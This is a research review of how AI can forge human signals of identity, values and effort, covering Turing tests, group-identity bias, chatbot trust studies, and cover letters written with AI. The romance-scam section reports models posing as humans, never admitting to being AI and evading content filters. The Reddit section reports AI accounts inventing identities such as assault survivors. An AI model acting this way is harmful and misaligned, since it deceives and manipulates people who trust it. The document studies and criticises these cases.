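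Some rules misled judges because they rested on an outdated idea of AI. Several judges decided ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be more polite. One judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it had "human vibes", while the real person had "human imitation vibes". Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted judges' accuracy in both groups.

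Readers can also miss obvious cues. Dawkins and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o used far more emojis than people did, so counting emojis should have identified its posts much more often than human readers did (61%). It also used more contractions and first-person pronouns than people, so a reader who took "I'm" and "don't" as signs of a human writer would have been wrong more often than right.

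An imitator who knows a rule can exploit it. If people take missing apostrophes as a sign of a human, a one-line instruction can make an AI leave them out. These judges also had the advantage of knowing that they were looking for a machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge transcripts from Turing tests, warns that these transcripts may contain more clues than ordinary conversations because the human judges often asked questions designed to expose an AI.

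### Us and them

Sounding like a member of a group also means having the right attitude to other groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn such attitudes. They collected 2,000 completions of sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from each of 77 models, and used a classifier to label the sentences positive, neutral or negative.

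For the 56 models that simply continued the opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. In human writing from the web, the figures were 68% and 70%. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or suit people's preferences generally showed smaller gaps.

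Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned several older models on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a positive sentence became 361% higher after "We are" than after "They are", up from 86%, and the odds of a negative sentence became 550% higher after "They are", up from 83%. One small model fine-tuned on Republican posts wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When the team removed the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the training posts, the model's bias returned to about its original level or below. The models had therefore learned the pattern from the partisans' own posts. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports similar gaps between "us" and "them" in Chinese.

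Instructions can have a similar effect without fine-tuning. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, gave political personas to models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. Conservative personas were more hostile to other groups, and liberal personas were warmer about their own. This could reflect how conservatives and liberals write or how other people write about them, since models learn from both.

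These results show that models have learned a broad pattern of group language, and that a persona or a few thousand posts can strengthen it. They do not show that a model could fool an insider, because the researchers measured sentiment and did not ask Republicans or Democrats to judge whether the sentences came from one of their own. Someone who knows no Republicans can still call Democrats evil, and real members may recognise each other by something much milder, such as which of their own senators they find embarrassing. A model can also express the right overall amount of hostility but direct it at the wrong post, which may be why tone made models detectable on social media even though many match the human average.

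More recent models can match the attitudes of much smaller groups. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tests how well models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduce the reactions of 207 Reddit communities. Models matched a community's average attitude, and how much its members' attitudes varied, much better when they were told which community they were simulating. But the comparison is statistical, so a model could get a gardening forum's average view of pesticides right and still write comments that gardeners would find unconvincing.

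### Judges who know the real thing

A better test uses judges who know what the real signal looks like. Guo and colleagues had two groups of judges rank a volunteer's real answers alongside AI imitations. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer preferred some of the imitations to the real answers. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often. Familiarity helped, as it did with fake accents. However, the sample was tiny, and the imitations came from a small model released in 2024.

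In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had an AI compete with Wellyanto's friends at imitating him. The AI could draw on ten years of his messages, a short autobiography and his personality test results. In each round, one of his friends chatted with two players and tried to work out which was really him. They discussed emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged questions about private memories.

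Judges chose the AI over another friend pretending to be Wellyanto in 7 of 10 rounds, and over Wellyanto himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show whether the AI was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he was. Ten minutes of text may carry few clues to who is writing. In earlier games with only human players, people who knew each other well picked the right person only 17 times out of 30.

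The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The AI had Wellyanto's habits but overdid them. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh", and said "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, although Wellyanto usually saved it for the end. When a friend called it incompetent, it let the insult pass, and the friend thought the real Wellyanto would have pushed back. A list of someone's habits would not prevent these errors of combination and timing. Even so, only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was long out of date by the time the study appeared, so a current model might make fewer of these errors.

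Imitating a friend is probably harder than imitating an unknown member of a group, because the judge can compare the imitation with years of memories of that friend. Some studies have used group members as judges, mostly for African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, recruited 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of interviews and social media posts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models had instructions and two to five real examples. Participants rated the models' writing about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, and did not find it mocking or offensive.

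That is a good result for models that were already modest when the study came out, but the task was easy. Each passage began with a real person's words, which gave the model a subject and a voice to continue, and participants were rating passages rather than trying to identify text written by AI. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, a 2025 study of the same dialect, used a model to convert sentences from standard English, and native speakers rated the results 7.97 out of 10 for realism.

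Finch, Paek and colleagues had less success with text (*Finding A Voice*, 2025). They had models rewrite a chatbot's lines in African American English at three strengths, and speakers of the dialect often preferred the standard version. At the highest strength, the models made more than three changes per turn to suggest pronunciation, which may have looked like caricature. Authenticity may not have been the only problem. Many of the Black Americans surveyed by Sandoval and colleagues wanted chatbots to use standard English in formal settings, even if the chatbots could write the dialect well.

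Speech worked better. Finch and colleagues used a short clip of an African American speaker, taken from a public collection of interviews, to generate a voice with the same accent. Speakers of the dialect favoured chatbots that combined this voice with light use of the dialect. Copying an accent, which would take an outsider months of practice, now requires only a recording. But listeners can prefer a voice without believing that it belongs to a real member of the group, and no one seems to have tested cloned accents the way Goodman and colleagues tested human imitators.

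Live speech may still be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that talk aloud, human judges correctly classified 73% of the dialogues. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. AI may therefore not be a reliable way to detect AI speech.

No published study seems to have run the most direct test of forged membership, in which members of a group talk with a current leading model and try to tell it from a real member. Such a test should also include human outsiders who have studied the group. If members caught 70% of the outsiders but only 55% of the models, the models would be better than the outsiders at passing as members. If members caught both equally often, models would have made forgery less work but no more convincing.

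## Do people trust an AI that seems to share their values?

A forged value signal helps the forger only if people act on it, and there are usually several steps between the signal and the act. A user may notice that a chatbot resembles her, like it more as a result, say that she trusts it, and then risk something on its advice, such as her savings. Any of these steps can happen without the next. She may like a chatbot and still check its arithmetic, or follow its directions to the airport without liking it.

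Most studies measure only the early steps, because asking people how they feel is easier and safer than letting them risk their savings. But what people say about trust doesn't reliably predict what they do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on humanlike agents, reports that people tended to say they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but did not always trust its advice more in practical tasks. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) pooled experiments that compared artificial partners with human ones. It found strong evidence that people behaved with similar trust towards both, but ambiguous evidence on whether they felt similar trust.

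### Models that mirror the user

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments testing whether people feel closer to a model that resembles them. Each experiment had 100 participants, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. Each participant chatted with two versions of a model, called Pat and Alex, and then rated statements such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I would chat with them again" from −2 to 2. The affiliation score was the average of six such ratings. It combines perceived similarity with liking, so it cannot show whether one leads to the other. None of the questions asked about trust, and participants had nothing to lose.

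In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The 89 people in the final analysis liked the calm version more on average (0.61 compared with −0.20). But the more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30), while the calm version showed no such pattern. So anxious people liked the anxious version more than other people did, but they didn't necessarily prefer it to the calm one.

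The second experiment compared an extroverted version with an introverted one, using data from 97 people. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts felt no closer than anyone else to the introverted version. Castiello and colleagues suggest that it is hard to come across as calm or introverted in a short chat. Someone who talks about a climbing trip is obviously outgoing, while someone who says little could be shy, bored or busy.

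For the third experiment, the team published its main predictions in advance. Participants first answered a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. The team then instructed one version of GPT-4.1 to match the participant's scores and another to reverse them. A sociable, untidy participant would meet one chatbot with those same traits and one that was withdrawn and orderly. Of the 100 participants, 64 felt closer to the version that mirrored them, and the average difference was 0.57 standard deviations. The preference was stronger when the two versions differed more.

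However, the mirror was also more pleasant to talk to. It sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones than its opposite, probably because people tend to describe themselves as fairly agreeable and calm, which makes their opposite disagreeable and anxious. The preference for the mirror was strongest among agreeable and extroverted participants, whose opposites would have been especially unpleasant to talk to. A fairer test would compare the mirror with an equally pleasant model that had a different personality. This objection applies less to the first two experiments, because everyone met the same two versions and the experiments looked at which participants preferred each one.

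People responded to the AI's personality even though they knew it was an AI. The instructions may have encouraged this, since participants had to work out whether they would get along with the AI *if it were a real person*. Some may have been rating the person they imagined. Castiello and colleagues also note that the chats were short, so the preference might fade or grow with time. OneReach.ai, which supplied the chat software, funded part of the work, and one author advises the company.

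These experiments extend homophily, people's preference for others like themselves, to chatbots, but they matched people with chatbots on personality rather than values. Two nervous people may want opposite things from their government, and a cheerful woman may share her gloomy brother's priorities.

### Matching priorities

Fewer studies test shared values directly. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a finding by Mehrotra and colleagues that people trusted an artificial agent more when its values were similar to their own. It also describes an online experiment by Ruijten in which dominant and submissive people each gave better ratings to a system that matched their own personality. The match made the system more likeable but no more persuasive.

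An older experiment came closer to measuring how people act. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 24 students search 40 sites in a simulated town with advice from a robot. At each site, students could send in an armoured vehicle first, which took about 15 seconds, or enter unprotected and lose health if there was a threat inside. They had to limit both the health they lost and the time they took, and each student could rank the two differently.

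The robot's model of these priorities was simple:

cost = w × damage + (1 − w) × time lost

Here w is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. In the team's simulations, meeting a threat unprotected did 10 units of damage and sending the vehicle took 10 units of time. If p is the probability of a threat, the vehicle is worth sending when 10wp is more than 10(1 − w), or

p > (1 − w) / w

Someone with a weight of 0.8 on health should therefore send the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%, and someone with a weight of 0.6 whenever it is above 67%. A robot that weighs health and time equally would recommend the vehicle only if a threat was certain, so it would keep advising a cautious student to go in without it even when a threat was likely.

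Each student completed three missions, with a different version of the robot each time. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities from their choices, but used its own when giving advice. The third learned the student's priorities and adopted them.

| Average result | Assumed shared priorities | Learned but did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
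| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Performance by the student's own priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust rose by about half when the robot adopted the student's priorities. Students thought they had done better, but their performance did not reliably improve. Their choices also matched the robot's more often, but Bhat and colleagues think that students had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices each time. If so, the increase came mainly from the robot adapting to the students and is weak evidence of trust.

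The robot based its advice on the student's priorities, so its signal of shared values was not forged, and some of the extra trust was justified. But sharing those priorities did not make the robot better at detecting threats. Students who trusted its estimates more because it shared their priorities would have been making the same mistake people made about "blaps".

The simulations also suggest that a mismatch in values damages trust mainly when threats are common. When threats were rare, trust could be low even if the robot and the simulated person were equally cautious. The robot kept recommending protection that usually turned out to be unnecessary, and the simulated person judged the advice by its results.

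### Warmth and competence

A chatbot's manner affects more than how similar it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) defines warmth as friendliness and competence as capability and coherence.

The 115 participants, most of them students, asked a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. About half used versions that differed in warmth and competence. The rest used versions that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Instructions to the model, Gemini 2.0, set each quality at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the minimal and medium levels.

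| Quality raised | Trust | Human-likeness | Similarity to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.54 | +1.02 | +0.84 |
| Competence | +1.97 | No reliable change | +0.71 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | +0.46 | +0.33 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, while warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Increasing either trait from medium to maximal added little, except that competence raised trust by another third of a point. But the comparison depends on how bad the minimal versions were. A chatbot told to be incompetent is hard to trust, whereas one told to be cold may still give a good answer about photosynthesis.

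Warmth and competence both made the chatbot seem more similar to the user, although neither involved copying anything about the user. People may feel they have more in common with a chatbot they like. The experiment measured perceived similarity as an outcome, so it cannot show whether similarity causes trust. It also measured only what people said, not whether they relied on the chatbot's answers.

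Some warm behaviour even lowers trust. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots. Some of the chatbots were instructed to validate the user's feelings, claim to have emotions or behave like a romantic partner. In one study, 628 Americans read a sample of the conversations, and in another, 3,646 people in four countries did. Readers in both studies found these chatbots slightly less likeable and less reliable as sources of information than chatbots without such instructions. Claims of a romantic relationship, such as a chatbot saying "Well, my darling" before discussing critical thinking, consistently lowered the ratings.

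The readers were judging how a chatbot behaved towards somebody else, and affection can look ridiculous to anyone who isn't receiving it. These results therefore don't show that the users would have trusted the chatbot less, but they suggest that asking outsiders to review transcripts is a poor way to find out how much users trust a chatbot.

Conversational style can also make bad advice more convincing. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer. People found the answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger is more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

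Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small warning icon, and others had a button for checking the answer, which only some of them were required to click. Only people who clicked the button trusted the chatbot less. Nearly half of those who had the option used it, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the benefit of an optional button is hard to measure. The experiment measured credibility and did not ask anyone to choose a treatment.

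### Labels

If people trust their own side, telling them that an AI comes from a rival country should make it less persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults. Participants read about a new model described as either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"), then debated it for three rounds about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both models were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

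Before the debate, participants rated the "Chinese" model lower on benevolence and integrity, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but considered it just as competent. The debate then moved participants towards the model's position by about 10 points out of 100, and the label made no reliable difference to how far they moved. They also didn't argue more with the "Chinese" model or concede fewer points to it. A further test by Liu and colleagues ruled out all but small effects of the label.

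Participants had noticed the label, since the team excluded anyone who later forgot the model's name or country. But a company's nationality gives little information about what its model values. Participants could also judge the arguments directly, and after the debate they rated the two models as about equally objective. A label may matter more when people cannot judge the content themselves, such as when a chatbot recommends a surgeon.

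Even telling people that they are talking to an AI does not necessarily protect them from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

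Tomaino thinks people give way because they see no point in arguing with something that cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, many participants said AI either could not hold an opinion or had one that was hard-coded. If Tomaino is right, people can give way to an AI without liking it, trusting it or feeling they have anything in common with it. A humanlike manner might then sometimes make an AI less persuasive, by giving people a reason to argue back. But exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may argue harder with an AI that tells them how to vote.

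### Four weeks with a friendly model

One conversation cannot show whether a friendly manner earns lasting trust. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a four-week experiment run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks. Every weekday, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes. Some versions of the model joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and showed an interest in building a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

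To control this, the team found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it, λ, while the model was writing. Instructions would have been a cruder control, because users can talk a model out of them. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it sought a relationship as strongly as possible, and at −1 it avoided one. The team could then measure how the effect of relationship-seeking changed with its strength.

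In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because participants had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never reliably rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

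Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants' reported sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while their sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people with a habit can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. The team estimates that one more person developed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably improved participants' mental health or social lives.

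The study's closest measure of trust, as distinct from attachment, was a reliance score, which covered things like acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100. The subject of conversation mattered more: people who discussed personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed government policy. Friendliness may therefore increase trust mainly by getting people to talk about their private lives, although the study did not test this.

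At the end, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Politeness may partly explain this. People also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, and overall the relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate group that had talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, equivalent to a rate of about 28%. The team did not assign people to these two groups at random.

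Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness (λ = 0.5). The most effusive version put people off, which fits the reactions to "my darling". Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale, and that newer models had been getting friendlier. Developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing.

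Some versions of the model could draw on a participant's earlier conversations and others could not. Among participants whose model could not, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did, because they took its friendly manner as a sign that it knew them.

### Romance scams

People are in more danger when they do not know they are talking to an AI. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend someone by text over weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The workers sent frequent personal messages, shared invented life stories and mirrored the target's interests and values. All 34 workers who were asked about AI said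 they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages.

The team then tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust on its own. Over seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It posed as an invented person, such as a 31-year-old software engineer in Mumbai, and used software that added typos, split up long messages and delayed replies. The human partners had similar backstories and six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

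Volunteers reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the AI's app, while 18% installed the human's. They also sent the AI most of their messages. Some briefly suspected it, but nearly all accepted its excuses. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. One volunteer asked about AI and was satisfied to hear that it was typing between work projects. After learning the truth, the volunteer said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

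This experiment covers more of the steps than most, since it measured felt connection, stated trust and an action. But the percentages correspond to only about ten people and four people. Everyone had both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the difference would be significant (p = 0.03). If even one of them did not, p would be 0.07. The human's app was also a puzzle game while the AI's was a productivity tool, and some people may just have preferred the tool.

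The experiment also didn't test shared values in particular. The AI came across as attentive, cheerful and keen to talk, while the human partners were members of the university talking to volunteers as part of their jobs. Real scammers have more practice and stronger incentives, so they might have done better. Volunteers had to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target could stop replying. Installing a harmless app is also much less risky than sending someone money.

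Gressel and colleagues also deceived people, but an ethics board approved the plan, the team screened volunteers for distress, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day. Afterwards the volunteers learned the truth and could have their data deleted. The team reports that nobody was harmed.

The usual safeguards did not catch the deception. The team gave the scam instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. These models are now old. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. Three commercial content filters also failed to correctly identify any of 250 simulated scam conversations. The few messages they flagged were harmless, because every message at this stage of a scam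 is friendly.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Some of the accounts claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They were forging signals of experience and group membership, which can make an argument much more convincing in these discussions.

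Members of the forum can mark a reply that has changed their mind. iAfrica reports that, in a draft of the findings, AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, especially since the forum's rules require civility.

A change of mind in a real discussion is better evidence of influence than a laboratory rating, though it put nobody's money or safety at risk. The overall figure also doesn't show how much the invented identities contributed, since the AI may have persuaded people mainly with clear and patient arguments. To find out, the researchers would have had to post the same arguments with and without the identities.

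The experiment caused an outcry when it became public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected that nobody had given informed consent. The instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had consented. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the forum's moderators also complained that the researchers had started to personalise the comments without another ethics review. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion using a simulated version of the forum.

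The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules, but argued that studying AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. They said they had respected users' safety, and had reportedly based the personalisation only on broad characteristics. Their case is strongest on realism, since a simulation cannot show how people respond when they don't know they are in a study. But consent mattered for the same reason, because someone who described a real assault to a supposed fellow survivor could not have known the reply came from a machine.

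Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. The university warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*, the university said that its ethics committee had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments begin. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

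## What happens when a trusted signal becomes cheap

If anyone can produce a signal with AI, people who relied on that signal will eventually need a different one. Researchers have measured this best in job applications. Tailoring a cover letter to a job used to take time and thought, but a language model can now do it in seconds.

These letters mainly signal ability and effort, not values. Someone who hires a programmer to fix a website doesn't need the programmer to share their priorities. But employers, like people reading value signals, can't observe the quality they care about and must infer it from something forgeable. How employers respond to forgery, and who loses as a result, probably car 
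ries over to value signals better than the size of any effect. Employers also learn from their mistakes faster, because they soon find out whether the website works, whereas someone who misjudges a friend's values may not find out for years.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button. Employers could not see who had used it.

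A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its goal, and counted double. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English. Applicants got no points for tailoring if they had pasted almost the same text into another application. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

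Employers used to highly value proposals tailored to the job. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $26, when the average winning bid was $113. This made sense because proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, and applicants who spent longer on them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
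|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth the same as one standard deviation in score | $26 | $15 |
| Higher scores predict a five-star job | Yes | No |

Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9, and those that took longer scored lower. Employers lost interest because they could no longer use the differences between proposals to tell who would do good work. The proposals had not all started to look alike, since scores varied more than before. Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star job, but employers couldn't see how long applicants had spent.

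Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information at all. They assumed that effort comes more easily to able workers, and inferred each worker's ability and costs from their effort and price. In the simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% because applicants had to compete on price and abler workers tended to have higher costs. Workers were about 4% worse off overall, while employers were less than 1% better off, since lower wages made up for worse hires.

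Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* presents the changes in hiring as if they had already happened, but they come only from the simulation. The simulation removes the signal completely and gives employers no new way to judge applicants, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The signal would underrate a brilliant programmer who writes proposals in ten seconds.

### Callbacks and interviews

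Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how far a letter's distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post. Before the launch, more tailored letters led to more callbacks, meaning the employer started a private chat with the applicant. Afterwards this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop came within the first month. Only about 17% of letters after the launch used the tool, so a signal can lose much of its value before most people forge it.

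*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a letter applying to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

The students with ChatGPT wrote slightly better letters (by 0.22 standard deviations), but recruiters were not reliably more willing to interview them. ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, but recruiters' decisions depended most on clarity and on the section about the applicant's motivation. Letters written with ChatGPT had nearly 40% fewer language errors but used longer words and were harder to read.

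The motivation section of a cover letter is the part closest to a value signal, because recruiters use it to judge what the applicant cares about. Most students asked ChatGPT for help with it, apparently without much success. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that ChatGPT helped less with motivation than with the closing paragraph. The students also used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so a current one might do much better.

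### Where the studies agree and differ

All three papers conclude that AI made applications less informative. Cui et al. and Abbas Nejad et al. both found that weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letters. But the first two papers used data from the same website, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The papers differ more on the consequences. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. The result for jobs filled fits the simulation, in which the share of posts that led to a hire fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The result for wages fits less well, since the simulated fall of 5% should have been easier to detect. A fall in wages may have needed more than five months to appear, or employers may have found other ways to identify good workers. Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people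 hired, so they could not test the simulation's main prediction. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate, also from a model, that AI could make the matching of workers to firms up to 0.8% less efficient.

Their findings also differ on whether readers can recognise AI writing. In the second Dutch experiment, 401 recruiters judged letters from the first experiment. Those who had to identify the letters written with ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. On Freelancer.com, employers gave tailoring less weight in letters from the site's tool than in other letters, so they may have recognised some of the tool's letters. Applicants submitted over three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button, so they were probably more alike than the students' letters.

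### Discounting the signal

The simplest response is for readers to give the signal less weight, which protects them from forgers but hurts people whose signals are real. On Freelancer.com, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some people who wrote without the tool had probably used ChatGPT, but the rest got less credit for their own work.

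Readers who don't discount a signal lose too, because they keep trusting forgeries. Employers who had recently hired someone on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter. Their experience may have helped the recent hirers notice the change.

Discounting a signal can also be a mistake. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But the judges became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because among them ChatGPT helped experts more than novices.

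For example, suppose experts' pitches score 7 and novices' score 5. If AI adds one point for experts and three for novices, everyone scores 8 and the pitch no longer helps a reader tell them apart. If it adds three for experts and one for novices, the scores become 10 and 6, and the gap doubles. In that second case, a reader who distrusts all polished writing would be ignoring better evidence than pitches provided before AI.

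### Asking for costlier evidence

Readers can also demand evidence that is harder to fake. When candidates could use ChatGPT, judges in the same experiments wanted 6% to 9% more evidence of other kinds, such as background checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations, tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job as a trial.

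These methods take time and money. Employers on Freelancer.com may get around 60 applications within minutes, so they can't interview everyone. A trial of 10% makes sense for a large contract, but on a job worth $113 it would pay about $11. Applicants with children or a second job may also find it hard to fit in several trials.

If readers keep relying on written applications, honest applicants may have to write far more to stand out. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how this can leave people worse off even when employers still learn who is able. Suppose that being recognised as a strong applicant is worth 12 hours of work. Without AI, a page of tailored material takes a strong applicant one hour and a weak one three. Strong applicants therefore have to write four pages, which takes them four hours, because weak ones would need 12 hours to match them and would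 gain nothing by it. With AI, a page takes a strong applicant 24 minutes and a weak one 36. Strong applicants now have to write 20 pages to deter imitation, which takes them eight hours, and employers have more to read.

In Vaccari's model, evidence such as a supervised work trial can end this contest, because AI is less able to substitute for the applicant. But being able to run more of these trials doesn't always help employers, because the company selling the AI may respond by aiming its product at weaker applicants, which can leave employers knowing less than before.

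### Relying on track records

Employers on Freelancer.com also relied more on applicants' reputations. After the tool's launch, the link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between reputation and job offers did not reliably change, so reputation mainly helped people get a first conversation.

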